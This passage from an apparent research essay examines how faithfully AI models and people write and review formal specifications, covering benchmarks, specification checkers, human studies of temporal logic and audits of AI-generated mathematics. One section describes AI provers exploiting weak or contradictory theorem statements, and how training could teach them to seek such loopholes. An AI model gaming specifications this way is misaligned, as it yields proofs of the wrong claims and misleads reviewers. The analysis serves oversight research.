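That signal exists only when the statement is false. A statement that is true but too weak is instead surprisingly easy to prove. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle resolved Problem 124, an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by giving a valid proof of a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the error in the formal statement until the system found this trivial proof.

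The same series of attempts also showed that the formal version of Problem 56 lacked an assumption, and that the formal version of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. An AI prover can therefore help find bad specifications, but somebody has to read the proof and ask why it was so short, because a list of solved problems would show Problem 124 as a success.

### How often models write faithful specifications

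Researchers can test a software specification by running it on examples. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. For each problem, the models received a description in English, the input and output data types, documentation and three sample cases. They had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, the tool for verifying Rust programs.

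Verus normally uses a specification only in proofs, so the researchers extended it to turn specifications into programs that could check individual cases. A faithful precondition had to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, and a faithful postcondition had to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. The problems averaged about 234 cases each. Many came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

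One of their examples is a search for the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from 0, the answer is 1, but a postcondition that only requires the list to contain 20 at the returned position would also accept 2 or 3. Testing with a list without repeated numbers would not reveal the mistake, because 20 could appear at only one position.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Newer models would probably do better.

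Without the rejection tests, specifications would only have had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. The difference comes from specifications that accept something they should reject, as the faulty sorting specification does.

Writing a specification was also a separate skill from solving the problem. On 187 problems where each input had only one correct output, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, but it wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (81.8%). A developer therefore can't assume from a model's working code that it understands the requirement well enough to formalize it.

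In practice, a model may have to write a specification for an existing program that may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this case with 1,403 C programs by human contestants, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Models received the requirement and the program and wrote a specification for the verification tool Frama-C. They were not told whether the program was correct.

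Verification against a faithful specification should fail if the program is faulty. Suppose a program should return the largest of three numbers but compares only the first two. It would pass a weak specification, which might require only that the result be one of the three numbers. It would also pass a misled specification, which requires the larger of the first two because it describes what the program does.

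| Specifications for 903 faulty programs, in Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and verification fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but verification fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled by the program, and verification succeeds | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak, and verification succeeds | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
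| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a specification confirmed as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true share is probably higher for GPT-5.5, whose specifications were often too complex for the automatic classifier. People who checked a sample of 50 judged 15 to be faithful, while the classifier labelled only seven as faithful. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off.

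The cases in which verification succeeded are less common but more dangerous, because the user receives a proof that a faulty program is correct. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models. Reading the code therefore creates a risk of its own, but it also helps a model supply the intermediate facts that a proof needs. On correct programs, 18.5% of specifications verified when the models saw both the requirement and the code, but only 9.3% when they saw the requirement and the function's interface.

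On correct programs, verification succeeded most often, at 22.7%, when models were given only the code. A developer who chose among these methods by success rate would therefore pick the one that withholds the requirement from the model.

### Restating the specification blind

A second model can compare a specification with its requirement, but it may approve specifications that are wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed at least one test.

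Amster and colleagues suspect that reading the requirement biases the model that judges the specification. After reading "sort a list", for example, the model may interpret the specification as describing sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. One restates the formal specification in plain English without access to the requirement. The other compares this restatement with the requirement, without access to the specification.

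In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list. The specification had the right general form but described a list without its last element. One model wrote that the result contained all elements except the last, and a second flagged the conflict with "front" in the requirement.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. Some specifications were faithful to their requirements and others were not, usually because someone had deliberately altered one or the other. All 182 unfaithful pairs in Dafny came with programs that passed verification. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so that a judge could not do well just by spotting edits. The score below averages the percentage of faithful specifications that the method approved and the percentage of unfaithful ones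 that it rejected.

| Method in Amster and colleagues | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the requirement and the specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

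Hiding the requirement from the model that writes the restatement, and the specification from the judge, seems to help. Scores fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points when the model saw the requirement, and by 1.4 to 4.5 points when the judge saw the specification.

Most of the improvement, however, comes from fewer false alarms. Compared with the single model that had the list, claimcheck caught slightly more of the unfaithful specifications in Dafny (94.5% instead of 92.3%) but fewer in Lean (88.4% instead of 95.9%). The simpler method would therefore suit someone whose main worry is approving a bad Lean statement. Stronger judges also gained less, and in a version where the judge could see the specification, the strongest judge had almost no advantage over the single model with the list. Most of the faults were simple edits, such as a changed number or a negated claim, and unintended faults may be harder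 to spot.

### Mechanical checks and their blind spots

Other checks look for signs of an unfaithful specification without relying on a model's judgment. Each detects only some kinds of fault.

A vacuity check looks for contradictory assumptions. The checkers by Ammanamanchi and colleagues try to prove False from the assumptions alone, which is easy if the assumptions include both x < 0 and x > 0. Mei and Douglas instead take a finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol, and run the proof again. If the proof still works, it can't have depended on the conclusion, so the assumptions probably contradict each other.

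Mei and Douglas added this check after an error in their formal version of the *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. One theorem made two assumptions about the zeros of certain functions, one about their order and one about whether the list of them was complete. A model had restated the theorem in English, and a judge had found the restatement faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that the two assumptions could not both hold, since a restatement can describe each assumption accurately without showing that they conflict.

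Counterexample search looks for false statements by substituting specific values, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10 or short lists, and testing whether the assumptions hold while the conclusion fails. This would quickly expose the faulty statement about b² − 4b + 5, but it would never expose a dropped part, because a statement that claims too little is still true and has no counterexample.

Mei and Douglas test formulas in a similar way, by evaluating both sides at sample points, but warn that this can miss isolated exceptions. In Lean, for example, x / x = 1 fails only at x = 0, where the left side is 0, and a randomly chosen real number will almost never be exactly 0.

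They combined these mechanical tests with two reviews by language models and compared the result with a single review by GPT-5.5.

| Statements tested by Mei and Douglas | Wrong statements among those accepted, GPT-5.5 → combined checks | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 → combined checks |
|---|---|---|
| Special functions, from their own project | 15.7% → 4.8% | 17.6% → 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% → 1.9% | 11.4% → 38.4% |
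| ProofNet | 14.8% → 9.2% | 8.0% → 14.7% |

The combined checks let fewer errors through but sent many more correct statements to human reviewers. Part of the improvement comes from the extra model review, so the table does not show how much the mechanical tests helped on their own. Some errors remained, and nearly one in ten accepted statements in ProofNet was wrong.

Testing a specification on outputs known to be good or bad, as Agarwal and colleagues did, can reveal that it accepts bad outputs. In the sorting example, checking whether the specification accepts an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2 is enough to expose the problem. But somebody first has to think of the bad output and know that it is bad.

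A more aggressive check is to try to prove things that should not be provable. For software, this means giving the verifier useless programs, such as one that always returns zero or an empty list, and seeing whether it accepts any of them. For mathematics, it means trying to prove a contradiction from the assumptions, or a conclusion stronger than anyone believes they support. AI provers make such attempts much less work.

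This kind of attack is particularly useful for formalizations that assume results from earlier papers. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, October 2026) proves part of a conjecture about the possible shapes of certain curved spaces. Previous proofs had reached dimension 16. The mathematicians used AI models extensively and wrote a partial Lean formalization as an additional check. The formalization's main theorem assumes up to 17 results from the literature.

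The kernel does not check whether those assumptions are true or match the published theorems. If a translation into Lean drops a condition, the assumption becomes stronger than the published result and may be false, in which case the assumptions together might imply anything. A sceptic could therefore ask an AI prover to derive a contradiction from them, or to find a proof in dimension 60, the next case, which the paper does not claim to settle. A quick success at either would suggest that at least one assumption is too strong, but a failure would be little evidence that the assumptions are sound, since a better prover might still succeed.

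Even if the assumptions are consistent, a reader has to compare the theorem's conclusion with the one in the paper. The Lean theorem is that the spaces are symmetric, while the paper's theorem is that they are, up to scale, Wolf spaces, a known family. An older classification by Joseph Wolf connects the two, but a reader who doesn't know it cannot tell whether the formal theorem is the right one.

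None of these checks can confirm that a specification matches what its author intended. Vacuity checks and counterexample searches examine only the formal statement, so they can show that it is false or empty but not that it is the right statement. Tests add information about the intention, but only for the cases somebody chose. Suppose a person asks for a list of customers sorted by name and means surname. A specification that sorts by first name has no contradiction or counterexample, and an English restatement matches the request, so only the person who made the request can tell that the specification is wrong.

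### Stumbling on a weak specification and seeking it

A prover can exploit a faulty statement without having learned to look for faults. Provers try many approaches and stop at the first proof that works. A loophole makes a statement easier to prove than its author intended, so even a random search would find loopholes more often than difficult proofs. The proof of Erdős Problem 124 and the contradiction in CombiBench are consistent with this explanation.

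Training could teach a model to exploit such accidents. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem whose assumptions contradict each other, and only the attempt in which it notices the contradiction passes. Training then makes the model more likely to check the assumptions for a contradiction before doing any mathematics, an approach that would carry over to every other vacuous statement in the training data.

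As with the verifier errors described earlier, a model is more likely to learn to exploit faults that share a trigger. It could learn to exploit contradictory assumptions or Lean's subtraction, because the same trick works on many problems. Leaving out a question about equality makes that problem easier but doesn't give the model a strategy it can use on others.

The best evidence that models can learn to seek weak specifications comes from the train puzzles by Helff and colleagues. Only the copy of the model trained with the weak verifier learned to rely on shortcuts. The specification in these puzzles was a check on a few labelled trains, which is closer to a test suite than a formal theorem.

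There is much less evidence for formal theorem statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim that provers will exploit any loophole, but they did not train one to test this. Researchers could test it directly by training one copy of a prover on faulty statements and another on repaired versions, then counting how often each searches for contradictions in new problems.

The incentive would be stronger if the same model wrote both the specification and the proof and was rewarded only when the proof passed, because the easiest way to earn that reward is to specify almost nothing. Wang and colleagues saw a possible hint of this pressure without any training. They let models revise their specifications for up to three rounds, using feedback from the verifier and a model judge. For faulty programs, GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and then fell, and it finished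 with 251, compared with 256 before the revisions. That difference is too small to establish a trend. The two weaker models produced substantially more faithful specifications after revision, rising from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so feedback from a verifier does not always push specifications towards matching the code.

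## How well people can judge specifications

Approving a specification instead of an argument protects people from persuasion only if they can tell a good specification from a bad one. Programs can detect some faults in a specification, but only a person can say what it was meant to require. Studies of how well people read specifications have had mostly discouraging results.

### Checking the rules of a game

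In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check instructions for a simulated robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag, bring it home and avoid the red players, who never moved. The instructions were formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on how measurements change over time. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, some plans could obey it and still lose, or no plan could obey it.

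Suppose the formula requires a blue player to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. This sounds right, but it allows a plan that loses the game. A player who starts at home has already met the second condition, so walking to the flag and staying there satisfies the formula.

The participants practised with feedback, then each judged 30 cases, earning more for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%. Half of the formulas in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

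Participants tended to err towards approval. They were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan. Finding one shows that blue can win, but a formula guarantees a win only if every plan it allows is a winning one.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems, scored only slightly better (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field were very confident, whether their answers were right or wrong.

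Participants saw some of the formulas as symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The English version removes unfamiliar notation, but the reader still has to work out what the conditions allow.

The participants were new to the game, worked alone and had no software to search for losing plans, so the 45% figure doesn't show how well professional reviewers would perform. Experts in formal methods don't usually check specifications by hand. But Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on readers other than the paper's own authors.

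In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, but people still found the specifications hard to check.

### Reading a formula and writing one

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) separately tested how well people read and write linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two of the researchers had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

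The participants were students on an applied logic course and researchers who had used or studied linear temporal logic (LTL). They translated formulas into English for some questions and English sentences into formulas for others.

| Group in Greenman and colleagues | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
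| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many errors came from a missing "always". The formula "if the red light is on, it is on three steps later" concerns only the first moment unless "always" precedes it. Four of the researchers misread this formula as a rule for every moment. People also often misread "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the larger student group and 9 of the 11 later students thought it might never come on.

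Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many misunderstandings in an earlier round with 90 students, so the error rates are probably higher than for typical formulas. But the formulas were short, and participants could sometimes answer correctly by replacing each symbol with its English name, without understanding the formula.

All three groups read formulas more accurately than they wrote them, which favours having an AI system draft the specification and a person review it. But the reviewer has to do more than paraphrase, because someone could correctly report that a blue player must be at the flag at some point and at home at some point, and still overlook the losing plan.

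### Reviewing what an AI system wrote

Studies of AI-written specifications have mostly asked people for ratings, which are much more favourable. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), models turned food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a format that describes software behaviour in structured English. Reviewers rated the specifications mostly or fully complete in 94% of 120 ratings, and judged only three specifications implausible. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs also gave high ratings to specifications from the SpecSyn AI tool.

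Such ratings measure approval, and Wen and colleagues showed in an RLHF experiment that approval can rise while correctness stays the same. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to plant faults in some specifications and count how many the reviewers found, as Siu and colleagues effectively did.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that drafts STL formulas, translates them back into English and revises them when a user objects. People brought 40 requirements and tried each with seven models. With the four larger models, they accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions, after 102 corrections in total. With the smallest model, they accepted only 3 of 40, even after 297 corrections, so they did not approve everything they saw. However, acceptance shows only that the user was satisfied with the formula, which may still be wrong.

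Specifications written by people are also unreliable. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) applied an automatic validity test to specifications written by people and by AI. The human-written specifications passed for 50 problems (30.5% of the benchmark), and the best AI-written ones passed for 59 (36.0%). The two sets of problems overlapped little, so comparing a human draft with an AI draft may expose mistakes in both.

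People can also specify what they want without reading formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program shows the user example runs of a system and asks which are acceptable. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each question split the remaining candidates in half, 20 answers would be enough to single out one of about a million. For the capture-the-flag formula above, a user would only have to reject a run in which the flag is never brought home.

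This avoids the misunderstandings that Greenman and colleagues found, but someone must still judge accurately whether a run is acceptable, even when it is long or complicated. One wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. The right formula must also be among the candidates the program starts with.

### What the screen shows

Even a careful expert can approve the wrong statement if the software displays it misleadingly. A proof assistant stores each statement as a data structure. The kernel checks that structure, but not the text that a separate program produces from it for people to read.

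Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) analyses how a proof system can display a theorem misleadingly. The problem is named after Randy Pollack, who had asked what a reader needs to believe a machine-checked proof. Suppose a type has only one member. Any two members x and y of that type are then equal. But if the printing program leaves out the type, the screen shows "for all x and y, x = y", which looks like a proof that everything equals everything else. The display can therefore mislead a reader who understands the text correctly, even when the kernel has checked the proof correctly.

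Wiedijk tested whether proof assistants can correctly read back the statements they print. If feeding the printed text back in produces a different statement, the display has lost or changed something. Several widely used systems failed. He proposes a small change to the printing program so that it reads its own text back before showing it and adds detail whenever the result differs from the original.

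Mark Adams, who wrote a proof checker called HOL Zero, considered what a client should do with a formal proof from a supplier it does not trust. Such a supplier might deliberately exploit the way theorems are displayed, for example with misleading names or notation. In his proof auditing procedure, an auditor replays the proof in a separate system and looks for added axioms. The auditor then reads the final theorem in a display the supplier cannot influence, along with every definition it depends on.

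His main example was Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof is enormous, but an auditor can check the replayed theorem by reading a few lines and the definitions of terms such as "packing".

Comparator, the Lean tool described earlier, automates part of such an audit. Its trusted file prevents the supplier's notation from changing what the client approved. But if the client asked an AI system to write that file, somebody still has to read it as critically as they would read a file from the supplier.

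### Persuasion about a smaller object

Most people cannot read Lean or temporal logic, so they will depend on an explanation in English. If the same AI system writes both the specification and the explanation, readers are again judging its prose. The explanation can be accurate and still mislead. For example, "the output is always in order" accurately describes the faulty sorting specification, which a program can satisfy by always returning an empty list. Amster and colleagues found that a model's restatement is less useful for catching errors when the model has seen the requirement.

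It is still better to argue about a specification than a long proof, because a specification can be much shorter and does not change. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents produced about 13 million lines of code to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody can read it all, but the theorem is one sentence: for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Someone who has checked that sentence and its definitions doesn't have to judge whether the rest sounds convincing.

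Review also takes less work when people reuse a specification. Thousands of theorems may depend on one definition in Mathlib, so a mistake in it is likely to cause trouble for someone. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues similarly that in software, one well-chosen invariant for a whole class of data can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For bank accounts, the invariant might be that each balance equals deposits minus withdrawals. A reviewer can spend far longer on that rule than on any one function, and can try to break it with test cases before anyone writes a program.

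However, wrongly accepting a specification means accepting every bad artifact that passes it, whereas wrongly accepting an essay lets through only that essay. Fewer people can object to a specification than to an English argument, because not every interested reader can understand a Lean definition. A system that drafts the specification can also choose any version its reviewers would approve, including a flawed one.

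None of the experiments above gave people the same claims as both prose and specifications, so we can't tell from them which form people judge better. Siu and colleagues' participants were wrong more often than most groups of judges in Wen and colleagues' study, but the tasks were too different to compare. The advantage of machine checking therefore depends more on many people being able to examine a short, fixed statement than on how well any one reader judges it. The advantage is greatest for a claim such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which is written in familiar terms and has been examined by many people. There may be no advantage when one busy reviewer accepts a long specification full of new definitions based on an AI-written summary.

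### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical release of 6 October 2026 made this a practical problem. It initially contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, and Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors and promised to publish corrections as new versions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

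Corrections began the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. By 9 October the catalogue listed 719 manuscripts.

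A complete formal proof would have exposed the sign error, but not necessarily the problems with statements and assumptions.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's zeros, apart from a known family, have real part 1/2. OpenAI claims in a manuscript that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had not previously proved this for any number below 1.

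The catalogue included a Lean version of this result but, according to Kang and Kim, listed its review status as "unchecked". The presence of Lean files therefore does not show that anyone had compared the theorem, its definitions and its axioms with the manuscript's claim, though the label does not suggest that the proof is wrong. That comparison is a much smaller job than checking the proof, and more people could do it.

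Outside approval was limited at first. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but that the group had not endorsed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an expert who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". He could use a formal proof to check whether the theorem is true, but it would not make the paper easier to learn from.

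The successes that Quanta Magazine describes are mostly formalizations of older mathematics. Experts concluded that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked. They were also satisfied with several projects by Axiom Math, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Axiom says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification. But Meta claimed in a May paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, and that paper was full of errors. Outside experts had to examine these projects to tell which were good.

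The ternary Goldbach conjecture shows what formalization can add when the statement is easy to read. It states that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5, so anyone who knows what a prime number is can judge the statement. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the repaired argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages, which very few people could have judged. A formal verification followed in November 2026.

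### Fifty theorems, written by hand

Most research mathematics is harder to state than Fermat's or Goldbach's claims. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) shows how much care a trustworthy statement takes. The team considered 207 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals*, a leading journal in pure mathematics, and spent ten months writing the main results of 50 of them in Lean by hand. They left out the proofs so that others could use the statements to test AI provers.

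Mathematicians experienced in Lean checked every statement for missing assumptions and unusual cases, and sometimes asked the papers' authors what they had meant. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for remaining errors. The team let the models look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs, since either could mean the statement was faulty.

| Result of the AI audit in Browning and colleagues | Papers |
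|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The paper had left out an assumption, which made its theorem false as written | 7 |
| The team had made a mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |

Expert authors and reviewers had missed mistakes in 22% of the statements, even though there were only 50 and they wanted each to be exact. The team checked the models' findings and fixed the errors before publication, and nobody has reported another since. This is the best evidence here that AI systems can improve human review of specifications instead of merely making it more persuasive. The models helped because people could confirm each reported mistake.

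The assumptions missing from the papers were nearly all trivial. One theorem gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, so the theorem as written would require a positive quantity to be no greater than 0. An expert reader automatically assumes ℓ is at least 2, but in Lean that assumption has to be stated.

Other conventions were harder to recover. In some areas, authors write "solution" without saying which of several technical meanings they intend, because specialists can tell from the context. Translating such a paper into Lean requires choosing a meaning, so the formal statement may need the judgement of both a specialist in the field and someone who knows Lean.

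By 2 October 2026, AI provers and their users had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs make it unlikely that any of the 40 is false, though some could still be too weak.

The method will be hard to extend to the other 157 papers, because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions they need. The team rated 74 of the 207 papers at the two highest levels of difficulty and formalized none of those 74. AI systems could write the missing definitions much faster, but Browning and colleagues say that each would need careful review to keep the dataset trustworthy.

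### Matching a paper with its Lean files

Browning and colleagues started from a paper and wrote the statement themselves. For OpenAI's release, the Lean files already exist, and a reader instead needs to find out which of the paper's claims they prove.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that makes this comparison for every definition and theorem in a paper. A conventional search program first picks up to 20 Lean declarations that might correspond to the item. A language model then checks whether any has the same meaning or only a similar one. Separately, an ordinary program traces everything the declaration depends on and looks for gaps. The model is not given this result and cannot change it, so even if it misjudges what a theorem means, it cannot make an unfinished proof count as complete.

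LeanTrail gives each item one of five labels: formalized, statement only, partial, planned but not yet written in Lean, or missing. In one project, the paper states that a single constant c works for every set of numbers of a certain kind. The Lean theorem introduces c after the set, so each set may have its own constant, which is a weaker claim. The two versions contain nearly the same symbols, so a reader could easily miss the difference in order. LeanTrail labelled the theorem "partial" and also found a gap in its proof.

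Venturim and colleagues tested the tool on 98 items from three projects. Two people familiar with Lean had agreed on the right label for each.

| Language model used in LeanTrail | Correct labels | "Formalized" labels that were wrong | Fully formalized items it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.8% | 17.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.5% | 0% | 52.4% |

The two models are almost equally accurate overall, but their errors have different consequences. Gemini sometimes classified a paper's result as fully formalized when it was not. GPT-6 Sol never made this error, but it raised so many minor objections that it recognised only about half of the fully formalized results. Needless objections are safer than false assurances for a reader deciding what to trust, because they lead to more checking.

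The last two columns rest on little data, since only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized. Half of the items were missing altogether, and these were easy to recognize. The gap search also does not count project-declared axioms as gaps, although a separate listing can reveal them.

Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every "formalized" label before relying on it. With LeanTrail, that person only has to compare one statement in the paper with one in Lean, and can see the alternatives the model rejected. The paper is the standard for this comparison, so if the published theorem leaves out an assumption, as seven of the *Annals* papers did, a Lean statement that correctly adds it may look like a mismatch.
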